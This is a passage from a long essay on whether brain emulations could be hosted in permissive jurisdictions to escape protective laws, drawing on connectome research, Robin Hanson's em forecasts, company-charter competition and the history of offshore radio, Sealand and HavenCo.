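# Regulatory arbitrage and the hosting of brain emulations in permissive jurisdictions

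## Emulations, mind files and regulatory arbitrage

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of copying a particular person's brain into a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The running model is called an emulation, and the stored data from which a computer can start, copy or restore it is called a mind file. Nobody has yet made an emulation of a human being. If someone does, some states (protecting states) may treat emulations as free persons and forbid anyone to own them. Others (permissive jurisdictions) may let people own and alter emulations, either by deliberate choice or because their legislatures never took up the matter.

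A mind file is data that can cross borders, so if laws differ between jurisdictions, an owner can run the emulation wherever the law is loosest. If enough owners did so, the most permissive jurisdiction might in effect set the rule for the whole world. No human emulation exists to observe, so arguments for and against that prediction have to rest on calculations about data and computing, legal doctrine, and the history of other industries that moved offshore to escape a law.

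### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the science, divides the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. Researchers first record neurons firing in the living animal. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers turn the diagram into equations, one set per neuron, and use the earlier recordings to tune them. Finally, a computer runs the equations, ideally connected to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements. The mapping destroys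 the brain, so with present methods a human emulation would exist only after the original person had died.

Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, and an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from 2026, compares emulation to software that reproduces the logic of an old games console so that the original games run unchanged on a laptop.

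Whether such a copy would have experiences is disputed. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that the case for emulation relies on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, not in what they are made of. He also reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, in which case a model at the level of whole neurons could miss it. This dispute is one plausible reason states might adopt different laws.

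### How far the work had come by late 2026

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, and several covering all or large parts of the fruit fly's nervous system. In September 2026 an international consortium published the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome to date. Even with AI doing much of the tracing, the reconstruction took 44 person-years of labour. But costs are falling fast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

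A wiring diagram is far from enough to emulate a brain, because it leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings of live activity have not supplied the missing information. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one, and recordings in the worm had covered roughly half.

The distance became the subject of a public dispute in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system. About 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, received signals from a simulated world. Every 15 milliseconds, the system read the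 activity of a few chosen neurons and converted it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers that other researchers had trained to move like a fly then moved the legs. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

Critics replied that the simulated body produced most of the behavior. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that replacing the connectome with a short script of rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes several tests, including whether the model carries the memories of one individual. The foundation argues that a model without them is generic.

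That last test also matters for the law, because these emulations are copies of particular people. Andregg answered that uploading comes in levels. If he is right, a state that protects emulations will have to choose the level at which protection begins, and owners will have a motive to argue that their products fall just short of it.

Mammals are much further off. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre and contains around 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that researchers will need another 10 to 15 years to map the mouse brain as they have mapped the fly's. The largest reconstructed piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or one part in 1.4 million of the whole. Within it, Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons among some 16,000 identified cells. Recording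 neural activity is harder still, since the methods that capture thousands of neurons in animals cannot be used in living people. A probe inserted during neurosurgery can record about a hundred neurons, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

Some engineers have run networks approaching the human brain in size on large computer clusters, but with heavily simplified neurons and no human wiring diagram. Those runs provide some information about hardware but very little about any person. A newer Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on data that its scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. A twin that learned to predict brain recordings would count as a simulation, in the sense above, unless it also reproduced the causes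 behind them.

None of this gives a date for the first human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal, so a large investment or a jump in automated tracing could speed up progress considerably. Analyzing the legal question doesn't require a date, only the assumption that human emulations will exist and be useful enough for someone to want to own them.

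### Four things that can lie in four countries

An emulation's mind file, the hardware that runs it, its owner, and the customer who buys its work can all be in different countries, so saying that the emulation is "in" a country is ambiguous.

Suppose a firm in a protecting state assesses claims for insurance companies. Before the state had any law on emulations, the firm paid an experienced assessor for the right to scan her brain after her death, and it now holds her mind file. The state then passes a statute that frees emulations and forbids owning them. The firm sends a copy of the file to a host in a permissive jurisdiction. The host, a company that operates the computers on which emulations run, starts two hundred emulations from the file. Insurers in the protecting state still send in claims and receive decisions, and only documents and payments now cross the border.

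In this arrangement the owner and the customers are at home, while the hardware and a copy of the file are abroad. The firm could also store the file in a third country, send it to the host only when needed, and move its headquarters to a fourth.

Files, hardware, owners and customers differ in how easily a government can control them. Files are the hardest to control, because they can be copied without moving the original, and police who seize one copy cannot know how many others remain. Hardware is a physical installation that needs electricity, network connections and a supply of chips. An owner has bank accounts and directors with home addresses. Customers may be the least mobile. For example, an insurer licensed to sell policies in one country cannot easily leave it, because its policyholders are there.

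The two hundred emulations of the assessor do not choose any of these locations themselves. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's observation that anybody with access to the system can erase or change an emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. He also borrows the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another when it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other party, and the other party is free to refuse. An emulation needs computing time just to continue existing, and the host can withhold it. So in this example only the owner has exit, the practical ability to leave one jurisdiction for another. The emulations could leave only if somebody sent their data elsewhere.

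### Arbitrage and races

The firm has engaged in regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how to carry on an activity so that a looser law applies to it. This differs from evasion, in which a firm breaks a law that does apply and hopes nobody notices. The firm's lawyers would say that it owns nothing at home that the statute forbids, and that what happens in the host's data centre is the host state's business. Whether they are right depends on how the protecting state drafted its statute. A single clause covering what its companies own abroad would make the same arrangement an offence.

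Arbitrage by firms does not have to lead to a race to the bottom, in which governments respond by loosening their rules one after another to attract business or keep it from leaving. A protecting state might watch its claims-assessment industry move offshore and regret the lost taxes, but still leave its statute unchanged.

Strict rules can also spread. When a large market sets a demanding standard for what its people buy, foreign producers must meet it to sell there, and many find it cheaper to follow that standard everywhere than to run two kinds of production. Scholars call this the California effect or the Brussels effect, after two places whose rules spread this way. It works through the customer, the one party in the example who is unlikely to move. But it is strongest where splitting production is expensive, and a host might find it easy to run free emulations for strict markets and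 owned ones for everyone else.

### Making law and enforcing it

A state's power to make law for conduct abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe) is much wider than its power to enforce that law there (jurisdiction to enforce). The protecting state in the example could ban its citizens and companies from owning an emulation anywhere. Such a ban would be extraterritorial, meaning that it applies to conduct outside the state's borders, and statutes and treaties already do this for some kinds of conduct. But the state could not send its police into the host's building to free the two hundred emulations or shut down the machines unless the host's government agreed.

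At home, the state's courts could still fine the firm, imprison the directors and freeze the accounts, and the state could forbid insurers to buy the work. It could also give orders to the intermediaries an offshore business depends on (banks, network operators, cloud companies and suppliers) if they have offices or assets in its territory. The statute's effect therefore depends less on its written scope than on how many of the people and things involved stay within the state's reach. If the directors emigrate and sell through a foreign reseller, the state can reach only the customers and the intermediaries, and if the customers are foreign too, only the intermediaries.

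### Three versions of the claim

People who predict that the most permissive jurisdiction will win can mean quite different things, and evidence for one version of the prediction may not support another.

The weak version of the claim is that someone, somewhere, will own emulations. One tolerant government and one willing host would be enough to make it true. Refuting it would require showing that states could close every such place, or that mind files are too hard to move or run in secret.

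The middle version is that owners will hold most emulations. Whether they do depends partly on whether one counts mind files or running emulations. The example contains one mind file and two hundred running emulations, and the host could start two thousand if it had the machines and the customers. A permissive jurisdiction with few files could therefore contain most of the world's emulations, but only if it had a lot of hardware, however lax its law. The middle version therefore depends on who has the computers and who pays for the work.

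The strong version is that states with protective laws will repeal them or stop enforcing them. This is the only version in which the loosest law fully becomes everyone's law. It does not follow from the middle version, because a state can keep a prohibition for generations while most of the forbidden activity goes on elsewhere. It could also come true before the middle version does, because a legislature might repeal its law out of fear that business will leave. Whether it comes true depends on how governments behave under competition, and the history of other industries is more informative about that than any fact about brains or computers.

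A state might also give way in part, by keeping its ban on owning emulations at home while letting its insurers buy decisions from the host abroad. The country would then rely on the work of people who would be free under its own law. This outcome falls between the middle version and the strong one, and a government under pressure from both its insurers and its voters could find it the easiest to accept.

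## The case that the most permissive jurisdiction sets the rule

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written about brain emulations, which he calls ems, since at least 1994. In a Reddit question session about his book on ems, a reader asked him whether society would embrace them or try to stop them. In his answer, reprinted in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he said he expected most places to go slowly, with commissions, reports and small trials. But "a few places will let ems go wild, perhaps just due to neglect", and those few could quickly grow to dominate the world economy. He thought this might cause conflict, but that the places that allowed ems would win in the end, and that ems might retaliate against the places that had held them back.

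### Allowing emulations and owning them

Hanson counts a place as permissive if it allows emulations at all, and he does not say that anyone there owns them. A state that freed every emulation as soon as it started running, and let it rent computers, found companies and copy itself, would qualify. His remark about retaliation even suggests that he imagines emulations free enough to act on a grudge.

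Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, similarly writes that many legal regimes could govern the creation of ems. His forecast depends on most ems filling jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. Strong global coordination could limit copying, but it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He thinks slavery is possible but expects low wages to remove most of the profit in it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had argued that total wealth would rise, so everyone could do better by accepting emulations, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

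A state that protects emulations could therefore be among the winners in Hanson's forecast. The claim that owners will hold most emulations follows from his forecast only if we also assume that places with owned emulations outgrow places with free ones.

Hanson's answer on Reddit was five sentences long and left most of the steps implicit. With the addition about ownership, the argument needs something like these premises:

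1. Mobility. People can get mind files, money and hardware into a permissive jurisdiction whatever the law says at home. The evidence that bears on this is technical: how large a mind file is, and what equipment it needs to run.
2. Cost advantage. The same work costs less there, by enough to repay the trouble of moving. No emulation has ever done any work, so the nearest evidence comes from ships that fly foreign flags and companies that book their profits in low-tax countries.
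3. Fast growth. The permissive places turn their advantage into growth that the rest of the world cannot match, and keep it up for several doublings. Arithmetic and growth economics bear on this.
4. No outside check. Other states do not attack the permissive places, cut off their supplies or refuse their products. The relevant evidence is the fate of earlier data havens such as HavenCo, a hosting company on a platform off the English coast, together with the record of extraterritorial laws and of export controls on chips.
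5. Ownership pays. Owned emulations are cheaper or more productive than free ones, by enough to affect how fast a whole economy grows. Here the evidence is the economics of slavery and estimates of what emulations would earn.

The first four premises imply Hanson's conclusion. All five together imply the middle version of the claim, in which owners hold most emulations, but not the strong version, in which states that protect emulations give up their protective laws.

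Hanson has treated it as an open question whether other nations would stop a permissive one. In a mailing-list exchange years before the book, another participant predicted that people afraid for their jobs would vote to restrict uploads. Hanson replied in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over* by asking how hard other nations would try to stop one nation from allowing uploads if that policy made most of its citizens rich. On Reddit he predicted that the permissive places would win that conflict, but he did not say how.

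### How quickly a small haven could catch up

Suppose the permissive places together start with 1 percent of world output. Everyone else then produces 99 times as much, so the haven has to go through about 6.63 more doublings than the rest of the world (2 to the power of 6.63 is 99). If the haven doubles its output every *h* years and the rest of the world every *r* years, the haven draws level after

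*t* = 6.63 ÷ (1/*h* − 1/*r*) years.

| Haven doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Haven draws level after |
|---|---|---|
| month | never | 6.6 months |
| year | 15 years | 7.1 years |
| year | 2 years | 13.3 years |
| 7.5 years | 15 years | 99 years |
| 12 months | 13 months | 86 years |

Hanson's *The Age of Em* takes as its working assumption that the em economy doubles every month. His colleague Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), called this its "single craziest claim" and quoted Hanson's two arguments for it. The first starts from special 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in roughly three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. Factories in an em economy can make workers as fast as they make machines, so the whole economy might grow at something like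 that pace. The second argument is historical. Growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson calls this historical pattern a weak clue.

Caplan answered that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources, and any crucial task that ems do badly and people must do at human speed. He expected Hanson to say that the em economy will start wherever the rules are friendliest, but argued that even those places have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. If the same ceiling applied to the haven, it would need about a century to catch up, as in the fourth row. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his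 blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that standard models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for human labour, and that growth rates have twice before jumped by a factor of more than fifty.

Two jumps are not many to extrapolate from. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a slower estimate. The essay is about AI, but the question is much the same because AI would also let an economy manufacture its workers. It estimates that physical capital would double about once a year once AI can do human work, although a later note allows that it might double faster. The one-year estimate roughly matches the second row of the table.

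Whether going slowly is a mistake depends on whether the haven's economy doubles every month or every year. Suppose the rest of the world spends one year on commissions and trials, then admits emulations and grows as fast as the haven from then on. With monthly doubling, the haven has about 98 percent of world output at the end of that year, and it keeps that share. With yearly doubling, it has just under 2 percent. A legislature would therefore have time for a long inquiry if doubling took a year, but not if it took a month.

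Hanson's argument from speed is strong against countries that refuse emulations but much weaker against countries that admit them as free persons, because those countries can grow nearly as fast as a haven that allows emulations to be owned. In the last row, the haven's economy doubles every 12 months and an economy of free emulations doubles every 13. That advantage is large by ordinary standards, but the haven would still need 86 years to catch up, which gives the protecting states most of a century to act against it.

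### Chips, power and customers

These figures assume that the haven can get whatever it needs to keep doubling its output. By the time it catches up with the rest of the world in the first row, its output has grown 99-fold in seven months. If emulations do most of the work, it needs roughly 99 times as many computers. If it uses as much electricity per unit of output as everyone else, it needs as much as the rest of the world combined. It would have to import the chips or build the factories to make them. Forethought notes that no country could now make semiconductors entirely by itself without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Foreign suppliers could therefore slow the early doublings, and a haven projected to double its output every month might wait years for equipment.

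A haven also needs customers. The two hundred emulated assessors in the earlier example earn money because insurers abroad send them claims, and an export business like that cannot grow much larger than its foreign market. One of Caplan's readers, Bill Woolsey, asked what all the ems would be producing, and for whom. Hanson answered in the comments that most of an em economy's output is the computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications that ems need to subsist. If he is right, the haven eventually becomes its own market and can do without foreign buyers. But a haven that begins by selling office work to protecting states depends on their permission while it is small.

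Forethought's essay adds a reason to doubt that small places can win at all. It argues that growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger, because more output pays for more artificial workers, who produce more output. In the simplest version of its model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger of two economies with the same technology grows faster and the smaller one's share of the total shrinks. A haven with 1 percent of world output would therefore lose share if the other 99 percent also had emulations and traded with one another. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow a world that trades. It notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, but the same increase would take the haven only from 1 percent to 8 percent.

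The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and Forethought is least sure of its answer on this point. Other countries can hire spies, break into computers, or buy a product and take it apart, and the leader's own companies will want to sell abroad. Stopping the spread is harder with emulations, because the argument already assumes that mind files and the software to run them can move easily into the haven. If so, they can move out just as easily, and the haven's head start won't last.

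A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagreed with it about small countries. The commenter argued that once AI systems have replaced the people who know the secrets, nobody is left to leak them and no human spy can get in. In the commenter's view, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This proviso is the same missing check as in Hanson's argument, and it matters more the smaller the haven is. Forethought's essay deliberately leaves out military intervention.

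### The market in company charters

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, describes how the loosest law could prevail without unusual growth. The paper concerns companies that no human controls. Another legal scholar, Shawn Bayern, had shown how to create one. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), signs an operating agreement that puts a computer program in charge of its decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. The company keeps its legal rights, and the program exercises them.

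LoPucki thinks legislatures can't forbid this, because governments compete to sell charters, the registrations that bring companies into legal existence. A company can register anywhere and do business almost anywhere else, but the law of its place of registration still governs who may control it and how much it must disclose about its owners. Companies can therefore choose their regulator, and since regulation restricts them, the government that restricts least gets the fees. LoPucki expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all". A legislature that tightens its own law loses revenue and changes very little, because buyers register somewhere else.

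A survey of eight jurisdictions outside the United States found that six, including the Cayman Islands, Germany and India, offered at least one way to change a company's place of registration in both directions without moving its assets or operations. China and Japan offered none. European law goes further. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though the arrangement avoided Denmark's stricter rules on share capital.

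Hiding the owner is not difficult either. LoPucki reports an experiment in which J. C. Sharman and other researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

The firm that owns the assessor's mind file could transfer it to a company with concealed owners, and move that company's registration whenever a government came close. But charter competition helps an owner mostly by hiding who the owner is. A charter settles how a company runs itself and what it must reveal, and does not oblige any other country to accept that the company may own a person. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize whatever assets and operations remain in its territory, and can make obedience to its rules a condition of doing business there, though he says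 governments have generally not tried to regulate foreign companies this way. He assumes, without argument, that governments will fail to control the programs directly. But an emulation needs a good deal of hardware, so it is easier to find and seize than a registration is.

A company of Bayern's kind could also work in an emulation's favour. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, lists an uploaded human mind among the things that could direct one, and he doubts that countries will agree on common rules to prevent it. An emulation with no rights of its own might then hold property and sign contracts through the company, and perhaps rent the computers it runs on. Somebody would first have to set the company up and hand over control. An owner has no reason to do this, but a sympathetic host might.

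### A reply from the study of decentralised organisations

Laws passed by Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont to attract decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) provide a partial test of LoPucki's theory. A DAO is a group whose members make decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The three states hoped to take business from Delaware, which dominates American company registration. If LoPucki is right, their laws should be looser than Delaware's existing law.

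State laws written specially for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are stricter than Delaware's ordinary LLC law, according to Blaszczyk in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* (2024). Wyoming requires a DAO to publish an identifier for the programs that manage it and to be able to update them. It dissolves a DAO that takes no action for a year or no longer has at least one human in control. Tennessee also dissolves inactive DAOs, and it refuses certificates to those based outside the United States. Vermont requires a DAO to describe its purpose and how decentralised it is. An ordinary Delaware LLC avoids most of these requirements, and its members can waive even the duties of loyalty and care that managers normally owe. Practitioners have advised DAOs to avoid the special laws. Blaszczyk expects the challenger states to fail and calls the race to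 the bottom "a fad".

He mostly compares statutes. Several hundred DAOs had registered under Wyoming's law, but he says it would take a quantitative study to measure how well the new laws work. He also accepts much of LoPucki's conclusion. He sees no race under way, because the ordinary LLC had already removed most of the rules. The loosest law was a general one that legislators had written without DAOs in mind. The same could happen with emulations. A government that drafts a special statute to attract owners will probably attach conditions, while a neighbour that has never considered the subject attaches none. This fits Hanson's remark about neglect, and it means a list of countries with laws in favour of ownership would miss many of the permissive ones.

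Blaszczyk follows earlier scholars in attributing Delaware's lead to the quality of its legislature and courts, an explanation less encouraging for a haven. Owners of emulations would want good courts too, since a host that runs a mind file can also copy it and sell the copies. A place where no law applies offers no remedy for that. Owners might choose a somewhat stricter country with reliable judges, or keep their contracts in one country and their machines in another, so the most permissive jurisdiction would not necessarily get the business.

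### Whether there would be anything to arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage requires governments to disagree, and Caplan doubts that they would. In July 2016 he argued that most people would not see ems as human, so neither would their legal systems. He says that human empathy evolved to encourage cooperation between humans, and that people feel little of it for anything else. With no legal or moral barrier, the people who make ems would choose docile brains to copy. An owner could also learn exactly how hard an em can work by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, and then demand as much from all the others. Caplan concludes that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He does not find this terrible, because he thinks ems would not be conscious.

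If he is right, owners have no reason to send mind files anywhere. The permissive rule would hold almost everywhere from the start because people agreed with it, and the loosest jurisdiction would have no influence. But his argument is about most people and most legal systems, so a few could still dissent. If one of them were a large market, owners who wanted to sell there would be in the same situation as the insurance firm.

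Hanson (2000) had raised similar worries in *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, asking what would happen if most people could not accept that a machine was conscious, or if the first upload were a cryonics patient (someone frozen in the hope of later revival) and so already legally dead.

His main reply to Caplan on legal status is that the first scans will destroy the brain. He wrote in Overcoming Bias that either the first people scanned regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody has killed them against their will. This is a good reason to think that the first emulations will have been promised decent treatment, but it is less clear who would keep those promises. The assessor in the example agreed to a scan under her own country's law, but she is dead by the time a host abroad, which has promised her nothing, starts her file.

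He also denies that owning ems would be profitable, and his own forecast doesn't depend on that premise. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes full control, in which the owner directs the slave's every action under threat of pain, from looser arrangements such as debt, in which the worker owes a sum but chooses the job. Full control suited galleys, mines and plantations. Most em jobs would be complex, so motivation and the risk of sabotage would matter more, and debt "should be good enough". Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, added that ems would be hard to supervise in practice, because they may run so fast that an owner who checks on them once a day leaves them alone for three or four years of their own time.

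Hanson expects that once about a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs, and there are a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. An owner who pays only those costs keeps the difference. That saves three quarters of the wage bill if wages are four times those costs, but only about a twentieth if wages are 5 percent above them, and a small loss of motivation among the workers would wipe out the smaller saving. Ownership would therefore be most profitable early on, while scans are few and wages high, which is also when a haven has the most to gain from an edge over its rivals.

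Hanson concedes that if the law allows slavery and someone enslaves even one productive em, copies of that em could fill every job in which slavery is efficient. A jurisdiction that allowed slavery would therefore need only one suitable mind file and buyers for the work, not a supply of captives or willing sellers.

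## The case that states can reach what is hosted abroad

An owned emulation makes money only if somebody buys its work, and most buyers live under a government that can fine them. Between 1998 and 2012, four American law professors (Jack Goldsmith, Tim Wu, Jonathan Zittrain and James Grimmelmann) used facts like this to answer people who believed that the internet had put data beyond the law. They argued that wherever data is hosted, governments can act on its owners and customers, and on the banks and suppliers that connect them, because these people and companies cannot move as easily as the data. They did not discuss emulations.

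### Acting on whoever is within reach

Goldsmith begins by distinguishing making a law from enforcing it. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (2011), an abridged version of his 1998 article, he notes that Tobago could pass a law claiming to bind the whole world, but could generally enforce it only against people in Tobago or with assets there.

Early writers on internet law were fascinated by the route data takes. Zittrain (2003) argues in *Be Careful What You Ask For* that governments have mostly found this route a poor basis for claiming power over a dispute, because a single email can cross several countries that have no interest in it. He says the practical answer, which predates the internet, is that a government can pursue anyone it chooses if it "can realistically make the defendant's life worse" for losing the case or failing to appear.

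He gives the example of iCraveTV, a Canadian company that retransmitted television signals over the internet. This was arguably legal in Canada at the time but illegal in the United States. Broadcasters sued in an American court, which clearly had power over the company because it had an office in Pittsburgh and one of its executives lived there. The judge seemed to care little about Canadian law so long as any Americans could watch. The company closed soon after losing the first stage of the case.

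Assets can expose a company in the same way. A French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from viewing online auctions of Nazi memorabilia. An American court then said it would not enforce any damages the French court awarded. But Yahoo had offices in France and sold advertising aimed at French users, so it had something to lose there. Gannon notes in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, a review of a book by Goldsmith and Wu, that Yahoo eventually removed the auctions from all its servers. Americans therefore lost access to them too, although the auctions were legal in the United States.

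A government that can reach neither the seller nor the buyer may still command the businesses between them. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu give the examples of telephone companies, internet providers and credit card companies, which are large, easy to find and anxious to keep their licences. They accept that some people will get round any such control, but argue that it "need not be perfect to be effective". Gannon compares such control to a speed limit, which many drivers break slightly but few break by a lot.

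If they are right, the weak version of the claim about permissive jurisdictions could be true while the middle version is false. Someone might always own emulations, but owners who had to find customers in secret and take payment without banks would probably never own most of them.

### Britain's law against offshore radio

Britain tried this approach against radio stations long before the internet, as *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts. In the mid-1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on broadcasting and played much less pop music than the public wanted. Entrepreneurs began transmitting from ships and abandoned wartime forts, trying to stay outside the three miles of sea that Britain then claimed. They made their money from advertising, and by one estimate Radio London sold more than £1 million of it in 1966.

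Parliament responded in July 1967 with the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which banned the broadcasts and most of what a station needed from land. British citizens could not take part in broadcasts from the high seas. Nobody in Britain could help a station, including by carrying goods or people to it, and nobody could advertise on one. Ireland's *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968* contained a similar ban on advertising and made it an offence to publish programme times.

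The British law took effect on 14 August 1967 and helped drive most of the stations off the air. Some were already in trouble, including Radio Essex, which had been unable to pay its staff the previous autumn. But Radio Caroline, the most famous of them, went on broadcasting from ships for another two decades. Officials had foreseen that the Act would not cover foreigners who ran a station with supplies from abroad. Other European countries were slow to ratify a treaty that would have cut off those supplies, and in the spring of 1967 Radio Caroline seemed to be preparing a supply base at sea that it could stock from Holland.

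The offences still exist. According to *MGN 366 Amendment 1*, a British government notice to shipping, anyone who carries goods or people to an offshore station risks an unlimited fine, two years in prison and the loss of the vessel.

A protecting state could copy this law almost clause by clause, making it an offence to work for a host of owned emulations, supply it with equipment or buy what its emulations produce. The two cases are alike in one important respect, the source of the money. Listeners paid the stations nothing, so the stations' money came from businesses on shore, just as the host's money in the insurance example comes from insurers at home. The comparison would be less close if the host sold mainly to customers in its own country. Radio Caroline's survival also suggests that the effectiveness of a ban on supplies depends on neighbouring states' cooperation.

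One of the broadcasters was Roy Bates, a former army major who ran Radio Essex from a fort a mile and a half off the English coast. A court ruled that the fort was inside British waters and fined him £100. He moved to Roughs Tower, an abandoned anti-aircraft platform seven miles out, and drove off a rival station's crew. In September 1967, less than three weeks after the new law took effect, he declared the platform an independent country, the Principality of Sealand.

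The British government offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. In 1968 prosecutors charged him and his son Michael under the Firearms Act after shots from the platform towards a passing ship. The judge found that the Act did not apply that far out, but added that Parliament could certainly have made it apply. Officials at the Cabinet Office then concluded that Bates was doing no harm and that nothing justified using force or passing a special law. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to twelve miles, which enclosed the platform, but it still left Sealand alone because evicting the occupants was more trouble than it was worth.

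### From privacy reports to HavenCo

In the 1970s several countries set privacy standards for databases inside their borders, and some companies responded by shipping computers and storage media to places with looser rules. A German association of detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Government commissions worried that some countries would deliberately offer low standards, and the phrase "data haven" began as a warning about such places. In 1978 Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, wrote a spoof feasibility study for a worldwide data store modelled on Swiss banking. Many countries eventually restricted the export of personal data as well as its collection, an early example of governments legislating against this kind of arbitrage.

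Science fiction writers took up the idea of data havens. So did the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers in the 1990s who wanted to build them and hoped that encryption would make government restrictions on speech unenforceable. In 1993 one of them, Timothy May, demonstrated a system for buying and selling forbidden information anonymously that was not based in any particular country.

Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, who held similar views, met at a conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. They ruled out Anguilla as a base because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could close a company down. They chose Sealand instead, agreed terms with the Bates family, and launched the hosting company HavenCo in 2000.

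HavenCo projected revenue of as much as $65 million by the end of the third year, followed by a share offering that would value the company at $500 million. Customers would use Sealand to store data that was illegal elsewhere or that they wanted to protect from subpoenas. HavenCo would refuse little besides spam, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. It promised armed guards and machine rooms filled with nitrogen, which nobody could enter without breathing equipment. The business plan listed only one risk from the Bates family, a breach of contract, and described it as unlikely: "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand."

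*Wired* magazine put the company on its cover. Three years later, at a hackers' conference, Lackey described what had happened since. There had never been any nitrogen, and the tower meant to hold the servers was mostly empty. The company had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cable to England was late, and then the firm providing service over it went bankrupt, which cut HavenCo off for two months. The satellite link it used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home connection at the time.

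Lackey broke with Sealand over a film-streaming service that Alex Tan, a Malaysian entrepreneur, proposed in May 2002. Tan planned to stream movies from DVDs he had bought, showing each disc to one viewer at a time. An American court had already ruled that a similar music service clearly infringed copyright. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey began to withdraw from the company, and that November Sealand agreed to take it over, restructure its debts and let him continue as a reseller.

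He said Sealand broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept personal computers he had left on the platform, and never paid the $220,000 it owed him. He called the company "effectively 'nationalized'". Michael Bates, who by then ran Sealand, disputes this. He says he too had put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. Under its new management, HavenCo forbade copyright infringement, and its website went offline in 2008.

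### Why HavenCo failed

Grimmelmann's history gives four causes: poor infrastructure, dependence on other firms, too few customers, and a host state that no law restrained. Not all of them support the argument that states can reach what is hosted abroad.

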